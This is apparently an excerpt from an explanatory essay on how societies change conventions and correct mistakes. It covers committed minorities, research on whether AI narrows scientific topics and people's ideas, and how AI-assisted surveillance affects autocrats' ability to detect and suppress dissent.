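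NOMIS Foundation's *Network engineering using autonomous agents increases cooperation in human groups* (2020) reports later work by the same researchers in which simple AI also increased cooperation in human groups. That experiment was about engineering the connections between people, so it doesn't settle how much random behaviour helps. Nobody seems to have shown that slightly random bots can free a large society from a bad convention.

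### How large a committed minority has to be

People who want to replace a convention usually keep trying, unlike people who deviate by accident. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many such people it takes to change one. They put 194 participants into ten online groups. Members were shown a picture of a face in changing pairs and earned money if they both gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people working for them who always used a different one.

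Minorities smaller than about a quarter of the group failed to change the name, while those of about a quarter or more generally won over most of the others. In one comparison, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the one that failed. Minorities could still succeed when the researchers doubled or tripled the payment for matching.

Random deviation would hardly ever produce such a minority. If each person in a group of 24 deviated 1 per cent of the time, at least six would deviate in the same round about once in nine million rounds. Even then, they would have to choose the same new name by chance and keep using it, whereas six people who agree on a name beforehand can start using it at once.

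The one-quarter threshold won't necessarily apply outside the experiment. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, beyond the wish to match, and nobody punished them for using the wrong one. A minority that wanted to change a religion or abolish a profitable form of corruption might need to be much larger, though it might need fewer people if most of the majority already disliked the existing arrangement.

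Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 2025) ran a similar game among language models released in 2023 and 2024. The models met in pairs, earned rewards for choosing the same name, and saw only a short record of their own recent encounters. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. They sometimes favoured particular names even when individual models had shown no preference at the start, so testing one model at a time would not have revealed the group's bias.

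Committed minorities could overturn these conventions too. The size they needed varied widely between models and depended on which name the group was already using, so it is hard to say in general whether societies of AI agents would be easier or harder to change than human ones. The researchers treated the committed agents as adversaries, and a minority that can replace a bad convention may be able to replace a good one by the same method.

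### Changing course on purpose

The ten farmers could also hold a meeting. If four of them agreed to use the new measure next time, the others would follow, and the wait would fall from 500,000 periods to one. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that the standard models can give unrealistic results when people can act together, and that enough random errors can take a very long time to occur.

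Sweden changed its driving convention on 3 September 1967, when traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right. The government spent years preparing, altered roads and signs, and had everyone switch at the same hour. Random experiments by individual drivers would have caused head-on collisions long before they changed other drivers' habits.

Better information makes deliberate changes easier. A farmer who thinks the others like the old measure has little reason to call a meeting, but a survey might show that all ten would rather use the new one. By reducing their uncertainty about each other, the survey would let them correct course sooner, even if nobody ever deviated by accident.

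To coordinate a change, people need to be able to talk to one another and have some reason to trust what they hear. Four farmers who promise to switch may each suspect that the other three will back out. In a country of millions, someone usually has to set a date or enforce the change, and whoever has that power can also impose a bad convention. Swedish voters rejected driving on the right by a large majority in 1955, but the government introduced it twelve years later. Accidental deviation matters most where nobody can organise a change or where rulers punish anyone who tries. Even then, protests can sometimes grow without an organiser as people see others join.

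A meeting can also choose only between measures that someone has already invented, and the farmers would be wise to see the new one work before they all switch. One village can provide that evidence by trying it for a year, with much less disruption than if 10,000 farmers each picked a measure at random one day in ten.

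## Is AI narrowing what people think and study?

A society that discovers a mistake can switch only to an alternative that someone has thought of. If AI leads people to the same few ideas, a society may have fewer alternatives to choose from. Researchers have looked for this narrowing in scientific papers, in the answers that language models give, and in what people write with a chatbot's help.

Their results bear on three claims: that people's output is more alike, that their beliefs are more alike, and that their beliefs have become hard to change. Suppose a hundred students use a chatbot to write about the causes of the First World War, and eighty of them blame railway timetables. Their output is alike, and if they still blame the timetables in an oral exam a month later, their beliefs are probably alike too. To find out whether those beliefs are hard to change, someone would have to show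 the students good evidence against the timetable theory and see whether they gave up the theory less readily than other students did.

People can agree on something and still change their minds. In 1997 most cosmologists thought gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. The next year two teams reported that distant exploding stars looked too faint for this to be true, and within a few years most of the field accepted the expansion was speeding up.

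### The *Nature* study of 41 million papers

The best-known evidence on science comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics to focus on papers that use AI rather than develop it.

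They trained a small language model, BERT, to find those papers from their titles and abstracts. The model first learned to distinguish papers in eight AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers. The researchers then used it to find more journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again on those. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Twelve experts checked 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications. Three experts checked each paper, and they agreed closely. The model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of AI papers that the model flags.

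Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't.

Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers sorted people. In the career analysis, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a single AI paper. If a random 0.75 per cent of papers used AI, a scientist with thirty papers would have a 20 per cent chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers a 2 per cent chance. Productive scientists would be more likely to count as AI users even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but this may not remove the bias, which builds up over a whole career.

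To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another language model, which turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random. If $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the average position of the $n$ papers in a sample, the sample's "knowledge extent" is the distance from $c$ to the farthest paper:

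$$KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Across 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in over 70 per cent of the more than 200 subfields. The AI papers also had lower entropy, which means they clustered more heavily on particular problems.

The other main finding concerns papers that cite the same earlier work. If $n$ papers cite it and $k$ pairs of them also cite each other, their "follow-on engagement" is

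$$EG = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

Engagement, the share of pairs of papers linked by a citation, was 22 per cent lower around AI papers. For example, ten papers form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs are linked, engagement is 20 per cent, and reducing it by 22 per cent would leave about seven linked pairs. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws scientists into "lonely crowds", in which they work on the same popular topics but take little notice of one another.

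### What the comparison can and can't show

News reports have sometimes misread the 4.63 per cent figure. ERR Novaator's Estonian article *Uuring*, for example, reported that papers with signs of AI use covered 4.6 per cent fewer fields of science. The figure is a difference in distance, and it depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample.

It also compares AI papers with other papers, instead of comparing science before and after AI. If scientists add 100 AI papers on 20 of the topics in a discipline that has 1,000 papers on 100 topics, the AI papers have a narrower range, but the discipline still covers all 100 topics. It loses topics only if the scientists abandon other work to write the AI papers. That may well happen, since AI users have better careers and others may copy them, but the comparison doesn't test whether it does.

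The fullest criticism appears in readers' comments on the newsletter Programmable Mutter. A commenter who works at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the matter, notes that BERT picks out papers that share a technical vocabulary. It will probably place papers full of phrases like "neural network" close together whatever they are about. Any group of papers chosen for a common method might look narrow in the same way, so a fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that use, for example, electron microscopes.

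Another commenter objects that the study counts decades-old statistical techniques, such as logistic regression and principal components analysis, as AI. This seriously limits what the study shows about chatbots, because it covers mostly older methods and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of generative AI preliminary. However, the pattern was similar in all three periods they looked at.

The fall in engagement also has a more benign explanation. The papers that cite an AI paper range 3.46 per cent more widely than those that cite a non-AI paper. If a biologist, a geologist and a radiologist all cite the same image-recognition method, they have little reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues reply, in effect, that some papers that don't cite each other are nearly identical. The closest pairs without a citation between them were 76.51 per cent closer than the closest pairs with one.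 But their sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pair in a larger group will tend to be closer by chance.

Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI causes these effects, and the political scientist Henry Farrell makes the same point about the career results in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful and was hardly related to a topic's popularity or funding. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) calls this danger a "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is there. If the availability of data is the cause, the remedy is to collect more data in neglected areas, as Zhicheng Lin, a researcher at Yonsei University, suggested to reporters.

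The *Nature* study supports the claim that output is more alike, at least among papers that use AI. It didn't measure what scientists believe or how readily they change their minds.

### Other studies of science

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar result with a different approach. They used a language model to identify the methods reported in the abstracts of scholarly works, drawn from a collection of 227 million. They then calculated the share of works in each field that dealt with the field's five most common topics. In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for works that used AI. It hardly differed between works that used other methods and works that reported no method.

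That last result partly answers the objection that any method would look narrow, though "other methods" covers everything from surveys to microscopes. The topic labels are also a problem because some of them, such as "Machine Learning in Materials Science", are partly about the method itself, so AI papers are bound to be common under them. The labels come from OpenAlex, the same database of papers that Hao and colleagues used.

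Other evidence points towards more novelty. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined over a million publications and rated their creativity by combining novelty with later citations. AI publications were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied existing AI tools stood out for combining earlier knowledge in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did relatively better at introducing new terms.

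This doesn't contradict the *Nature* study. If hundreds of laboratories applied neural networks to alloy design, each early paper would combine ideas that scientists had rarely put together, yet the papers would closely resemble one another. A society that needs alternatives has to care about how varied the papers are as a group, as well as how novel each one is.

Some AI tools may widen the range of topics people study. The commenter from Google DeepMind cites a study funded by the company, which found that AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had helped researchers work out the structures of proteins in less-studied areas. The effect could depend on the AI's ability. In the economist Joshua Gans's models, as described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), modest AI makes familiar topics easier to work on, so scientists stay with them, whereas sufficiently capable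 AI encourages them to explore further. If he is right, studies of older tools may be a poor guide to the effects of newer ones.

Researchers have only begun to measure the effect of chatbots. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analysed almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science. In medicine, the range of ideas first widened with the use of language models, then narrowed. Ding and colleagues mention another recent finding, that AI-assisted grant proposals in American health research were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier work.

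Chatbots could influence the choice of topics more than older tools did, because scientists can ask them what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves once they had a specific question. The effect on the range of science may therefore depend partly on whether a chatbot suggests the same thing to everyone.

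### How similar the models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using requests that have many good answers. They collected about 26,000 such requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and chose 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 language models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness.

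They compared answers with a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A similarity near 1 means two answers say almost the same thing, and a similarity near 0 means they are unrelated. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river, with a smaller group of answers about weaving.

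Someone who asks several AI models for a second opinion may therefore get much the same answer from each. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because the models share training data or because some learned from the output of others, but they couldn't check because companies keep the details secret.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less alarming than they look. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2 between random pairs of answers. Most of those pairs came from different requests, however, whereas any two metaphors about time will share a subject, a format and several words. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between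 20 and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains much of the effect but not all of it.

They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. About 80 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, while others compared time to sculptors, pickpockets, fires and glaciers. The answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 6.2 metaphors. This overstates the variety, because some models listed several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the figure was 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

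Neither study included people's answers to the same questions. The models are no less original than people if 80 per cent of people would also compare time to a river, but much narrower if people would give forty different answers. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that models' answers are alike, but not that AI makes anything more alike than it would otherwise be.

The two teams also draw different practical lessons. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users can easily deal with the problem themselves. Jiang and colleagues would rather have developers build variety in during training, because otherwise each user has to know about the problem and act on it. A user who sees one good answer can't tell that many other people got the same one.

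### People who write and think with AI

Several experiments have tested whether similar answers from AI also make people's work similar. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from an AI. Judges rated the stories of writers who could use up to five AI ideas as about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful than those of writers without help. But the stories written with AI ideas were more like one another than those written without help.

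Other early experiments showed the same tendency on a smaller scale. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes work by Barrett Anderson and colleagues, in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that people who used an AI image generator for a design task produced less varied and less original designs than people who used an image search or no tool. Those who used the generator often copied details from its pictures.

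Anyone who judges work one piece at a time will miss this narrowing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that a measure of an essay's quality can't show how similar the essay has become to everyone else's. A teacher may see better essays each year and have no reason to suspect that variety has been lost. This resembles the hospital whose accuracy score rose while its patients did worse, because in both cases the measure in use doesn't show that anything is wrong.

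All of these experiments examined work that people produced with AI available. If the similarity persisted when they worked without AI, that would be stronger evidence of a change in their thinking. Qinghan Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 61 college students. Some used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, and later everyone worked without it. The ChatGPT users lost their advantage in creativity, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the other students. This suggests that they had picked up habits of thought as well as borrowing sentences. The evidence is preliminary because the sample was small and included only students, and a month-long follow-up is short compared with the decades that matter for lock-in.

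A few researchers have tried to counteract the effect. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), a small experiment, gave 16 people a writing tool that showed where AI answers agree. Ten said it had changed how they thought about AI-generated text. One preferred to see the consensus and rewrite without automatic help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that several assistants with different roles would expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one would, though they could also be more distracting.

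### Go players and more varied ideas

AI has also led people away from old habits. For generations, Go teachers told their pupils not to invade a corner at its "3-3 point" early in the game. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, strong programs began to play this move often, and professionals took it up. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these new moves were more closely linked to good play than earlier new moves had been.

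The study measures how players' moves differ from those of the past. It doesn't show whether players became more or less alike, and they might all be learning from the same few programs. Still, the 3-3 invasion is a clear case of AI helping people correct a long-held belief.

Go programs had two advantages over a chatbot that gives advice on politics or history. The strongest learned largely by playing against themselves, so they could discover moves no human had tried, while language models learn mainly from what people have written. Go players can also soon find out whether a new move wins games, whereas advice on politics is much harder to check.

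However, seeing ideas from a language model can also make a group's own ideas more varied. In an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 people from over 40 countries suggested new uses for everyday objects. Before answering, each person saw examples from earlier participants or ChatGPT. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more diverse, although individual ideas were no more creative. A small number of ChatGPT examples did not increase diversity.

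This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Doshi and Hauser's, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers started from their own imaginations. Ashkinaze's participants always saw someone else's ideas, and people who see only each other's ideas may copy them too. AI probably narrows a group's range of ideas when it replaces independent thought, and may widen it when members would otherwise copy each other. Both experiments measured what people produced, and neither followed them long enough to show what they came to believe.

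### Whether shared ideas become hard to change

In a 2023 experiment that measured beliefs directly, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write on whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant that favoured one side leaned towards that side, both in their text and in a survey afterwards. An assistant with a consistent slant and hundreds of millions of users could therefore make people's beliefs more alike. But the experiment also shows that people's opinions were still easy to change.

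In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had over 2,000 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it using specific evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted for at least two months. Conspiracy theories are supposed to be among the hardest beliefs to give up, so this is good evidence that AI can make entrenched beliefs easier to change, though that would be less reassuring if the AI were wrong.

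None of the studies in this area shows that AI has made beliefs harder to change. The WildChat analysis of chatbot conversations didn't test how people responded to contrary evidence. A direct test would be to give some people but not others regular access to an AI for several years, then show both groups strong evidence against something most of them believed, and compare how much each group changed its mind.

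Similar methods could do lasting damage in science if they all had the same blind spot. James Evans, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, has warned of "methodological monocultures", according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Employers who share a hiring model run a similar risk, because they may all overlook the same applicants. Scientists would take longer to find errors, which is a different problem from studying a smaller range of topics.

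Castro-Torres and colleagues found that journals retract AI papers more often than other papers in most health and social sciences. In dentistry, the rate was 0.92 per 1,000 publications for AI papers and 0.44 for others. Retraction is a form of correction, so the higher rate could mean that AI papers contain more mistakes, that other scientists check them more carefully, or both.

A possible loss of negative results is more worrying. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that the share of papers with only statistically significant findings rose sharply in medicine and social science after ChatGPT's release. Other things also changed in those years, so the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the rise. But doctors need to know when a treatment fails in a trial. If researchers stop publishing such results, a false belief about the treatment could survive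 even in a field that studies a wide range of topics.

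## Can rulers who watch everyone still be corrected?

People who fear their government keep their complaints private and may praise it in public, which gives the government too favourable a picture of itself. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a view one doesn't privately hold. It hides mistakes from rulers, but it has also kept rulers from seeing revolutions coming until it was too late to stop them.

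### Why the revolutions of 1989 surprised everyone

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, published seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why revolutions surprise even people with excellent information and a great deal to lose. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

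In Kuran's model, everyone publicly supports either the government or the opposition. The more supporters a side has, the better it can reward them. People also dislike pretending, and their discomfort grows with the gap between their public and private positions. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so each person weighs only the rewards against the discomfort. Someone who hates the government will therefore publicly support it while few others oppose it, and come out against it once enough others have.

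Discontent can then grow for years without showing. Kuran measures how close a quiet society is to a revolution by its "revolutionary potential". If the opposition starts with no public supporters, this is

$$R = g - h$$

where $g$ is the share of the public it would end up with, and $h$ is the share that people must expect it to have before the movement starts growing by itself. In one of his examples, the opposition would end with 80 per cent but people must first expect 50, so $R$ is 0.3. In another, it would win everyone once people expected 20 per cent, so $R$ is 0.8. In both cases the government has unanimous public support, and an observer who sees only public behaviour can't tell them apart.

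Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule and so misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. In a survey in early 1990, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Some governments polled their citizens but guarded the results. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion reminded poll-takers not to show it even to friends.

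Hidden opinions can't be the whole explanation. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev signalled that they would not intervene. That made opposition safer, so people might have protested even if their opinions had always been public. Kuran's theory is also hard to test, because nobody can measure beforehand how much support each person would need to see before joining in. Lustick and Miodownik, in *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, tested it on simulated people. Such simulations can show when cascades would occur under the theory's assumptions, but not how often real revolutions work this way.

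A revolution doesn't always correct a mistake. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments invariably turn to repression and indoctrination, and that their targets include people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests this is because the new leaders remember how quickly support for the old ones collapsed.

### How few people a ruler has to stop

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already described people by their *threshold*, the number of others who must act before they will. He used riots as an example, because a rioter in a large crowd is less likely to get caught.

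Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of protesters a person needs to see before joining. The person with threshold 0 protests alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two protesters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all ten join. Now suppose the police arrest the person with threshold 1 the night before. The person with threshold 0 still protests, but the next person needs to see two protesters and there is only one. Nobody else joins, although the remaining nine people dislike the government as much as before.

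Knowing the thresholds lets the police prevent a protest with far fewer arrests. If they arrest one of the ten at random, an average of 4.5 people still protest, but if they arrest the one with threshold 0, nobody does. The protest in this example is unusually fragile because each step depends on one person. With thirty people, three at each threshold, the police have to arrest all three with threshold 0 to prevent any protest. If they instead arrest fifteen people at random, they have only about a one-in-nine chance of catching all three.

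A ruler with this knowledge could also leave hardly any trace. The other 27 would see a quiet street and might never learn that all of them had been willing to protest. Kuran told the magazine Persuasion that revolutions wouldn't surprise anyone if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. If everyone could read them, the 27 could agree on a time to protest together. But if only the ruler could, he would know whom to arrest, and the 27 would learn nothing about one another.

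Thresholds are much harder to discover than phone numbers, and people may not know their own. Arrests can also change them. If news of the three arrests angers everyone else enough to lower their thresholds by one, three new people will protest without waiting for anyone else, and the other 24 will follow. A ruler therefore has to predict how people will respond to repression as well as how they would behave without it.

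### What the Stasi could and couldn't see

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 189,000 informers in 1989, together roughly one for every sixty people. On 31 August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether the country was about to see another uprising like the one in June 1953. One assured him that it wasn't, because their job was to prevent it. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig.

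The Stasi had informers in most opposition groups, but according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised the Leipzig crowd. In terms of the example, the Stasi knew who had the lowest thresholds but had little idea how many others would follow them. AI that read everyone's messages might have estimated that number better.

Missing information was only part of the failure. Stasi reports in 1989 described widespread anger about shortages, travel restrictions and the rigged local elections that May. The leaders had these warnings and could have offered reforms much earlier, but they didn't want to. With better surveillance, they would have learned more about a problem they were already refusing to deal with.

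### Elections that losers accept

Voters can replace a government without a revolution, as long as the loser accepts the result. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that losers comply because election outcomes are uncertain. A party that loses today may win later, and that chance can be worth more to it than trying to seize power by force.

Suppose, for example, that one term in office is worth 1 to a party, and each later term is worth 80 per cent as much as the one before. Holding power permanently, starting now, is then worth 5. For a party that has just lost and has an even chance in every future election, waiting is worth 2. It could instead attempt a coup with a 50 per cent chance of gaining permanent power, but the fighting would subtract 1 from the value. The coup is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, so the party waits. If its chance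 of winning each election fell below 37.5 per cent, the coup would be the better choice.

If a perfectly reliable forecast shows that the party will lose the next election too, while later ones remain even, waiting is worth 1.6 and the party still complies. If the forecast shows that it will lose the next two, waiting is worth only 1.28 and a coup becomes more attractive. The rival party gains as much as this one loses, so the average value of waiting is still 2. But a democracy needs every major party to comply. The forecast removes the unlucky side's reason to cooperate, as it does when farmers learn too early whose harvest the storm will destroy.

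This is less worrying because parties can respond to forecasts. A party that learns it will lose with its current policies can adopt more popular ones, and if both parties do this, elections may become closer. The danger is greater where votes hardly depend on policy. The Ulster Unionists won every election to Northern Ireland's parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972, largely because most Protestants voted for them and Protestants were the majority. Catholics had little hope of winning power by voting, and by 1972 a violent conflict had begun. The case illustrates Przeworski's argument but doesn't prove it, because many other grievances contributed to the conflict, including discrimination in housing and jobs.

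AI forecasters have so far shown skill over periods of months, but the example requires reliable forecasts over two full terms. A more immediate risk is that only the government can forecast well. A government that foresees defeat a year ahead has a year to redraw constituencies, ban a candidate or postpone the vote.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI helps an autocratic government suppress unrest. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from the news, to collect 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition firms.

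When a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) had unrest, its security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer police, and a larger share of those they hired had skilled desk jobs.

Police buy the most facial-recognition AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with and without it doesn't show whether it works. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is beyond the police's control. Suppose a fine spring adds ten protests in a prefecture with little of this AI but only six in a similar one with a lot. The AI has then probably prevented about four. In the real data, weather that encourages unrest did have less effect in prefectures whose police had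 accumulated more AI. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, and neither did a history of unrest, so some other feature of these places is less likely to explain the result.

The technology may work partly by removing the safety of crowds that Granovetter described. If 10,000 people protest and the police can arrest only 100 on the spot, each protester runs a 1 per cent risk of arrest. If cameras identify everyone, the police can visit the other 9,900 at home over the following months. People's thresholds then rise, because a larger crowd no longer protects them as much.

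Beraja and colleagues also found that the purchases improved the technology. Within two years of its first contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing 48.6 per cent more software, including software for ordinary businesses. Because the government gets better tools of control and the industry gets a reliable customer, the arrangement has a form of increasing returns and could help to entrench the regime. The researchers don't claim, however, that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

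Their study is good evidence that facial recognition suppresses local unrest, but not that it removes the grievances behind the unrest. The technology may even make those grievances harder for Beijing to see. The researchers mention that some scholars think the central government learns from news of local protests what local officials would rather conceal. Police who prevent those protests may be depriving their own leaders of a sign that something is wrong.

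More recent evidence shows surveillance reaching further into private life. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how the authorities in Xinjiang combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. At a parade in September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and very long lives. Law (2026) reports in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* that a man then joked about immortality in a private WeChat message to a colleague, who never received it.

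### How fear spoils the data

AI that looks for dissent has to learn what dissent looks like. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) and Yang's later work describe how rulers make this harder for themselves. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a 2025 conference paper, Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the less useful information their words contain. Suppose a thousand people used to write openly that the leader should resign. After a crackdown, ten still do, and several hundred make the same point with puns. A model trained on their posts now has a hundredth as many plain examples, and nobody has labelled the puns as dissent.

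Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to detect politically sensitive content. He concluded that self-censorship and preference falsification can severely impair AI built for censorship. Its accuracy falls as repression increases and is especially poor in a crisis, when the government needs it most.

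Governments can partly make up for this with social media posts from freer countries, where people say what they think. Yang and Roberts think this data is valuable for repressive AI. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator in exile, is more sceptical, because people on Weibo use slang and coded jokes that rarely appear on Western sites. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write as plainly as possible so that censors can't learn the codes from them. Chinese censors still rely on human reviewers for ambiguous posts.

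The data problem limits some kinds of surveillance much more than others. People can hide their opinions more easily than where they slept, whom they phoned or what they bought. An AI trained on data from frightened people may therefore be poor at judging what they believe but still good at tracking where they go.

Rulers also need to know whether their policies work, and *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make this harder for them. In a passage quoted by MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, it warns that AI can reinforce autocrats' "ideologies and fantasies" and weaken their understanding of the real world. For example, officials who fear punishment might falsely report a good harvest, and a model trained on their reports would forecast another. Officials would then have even more reason to report a good harvest the next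 year. This resembles the loop between a chatbot and its users, except that the officials know the data they supply is false.

Officials have manipulated the information their leaders use to monitor them, even without AI. *Juking the Stats* explains that leaders use economic statistics as an easy way to monitor their subordinates, which gives the subordinates a motive to make the figures look better. In Chinese provinces, reported economic growth exceeded growth in electricity use by a wider margin in years of leadership change, when good figures could matter most to careers. Leaders may be able to get around this by checking electricity use, satellite images or other data that nobody has thought of falsifying. But once they start judging officials by electricity use, some officials will waste electricity to raise the figure.

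### When almost everyone the system flags is innocent

Even with honest data, a government that searches for rare enemies will mostly flag innocent people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 others, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The government can demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it will then miss more of the real threats.

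Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma" and argue that no improvement in AI can remove it. Their arithmetic doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If a second test were also 99 per cent accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 100 innocent people would fail both, and only about one would also fail a third such test. In practice the errors would overlap, because someone who behaves oddly for innocent reasons may look suspicious on every test. Still, tests can improve, and better tests would raise fewer false alarms.

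The dilemma also restrains a ruler only if false alarms harm him. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to waste police time and anger innocent people. That may be true in Shanghai, but in Xinjiang the authorities detained people on a huge scale and kept control. A government using surveillance to prevent a catastrophe might likewise accept 10,000 false alarms. The argument is better evidence that predicting dissent is wasteful and unjust than that it fails.

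### How China gave up zero-Covid

For almost three years, China tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine them to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The bank's customer list was enough to do this, so the police didn't have to arrest anyone or predict who would go.

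In late November 2022, after a deadly fire in a locked-down area of Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against the Covid restrictions. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to detect. On 7 December the government announced the most sweeping relaxation of the restrictions since the pandemic began.

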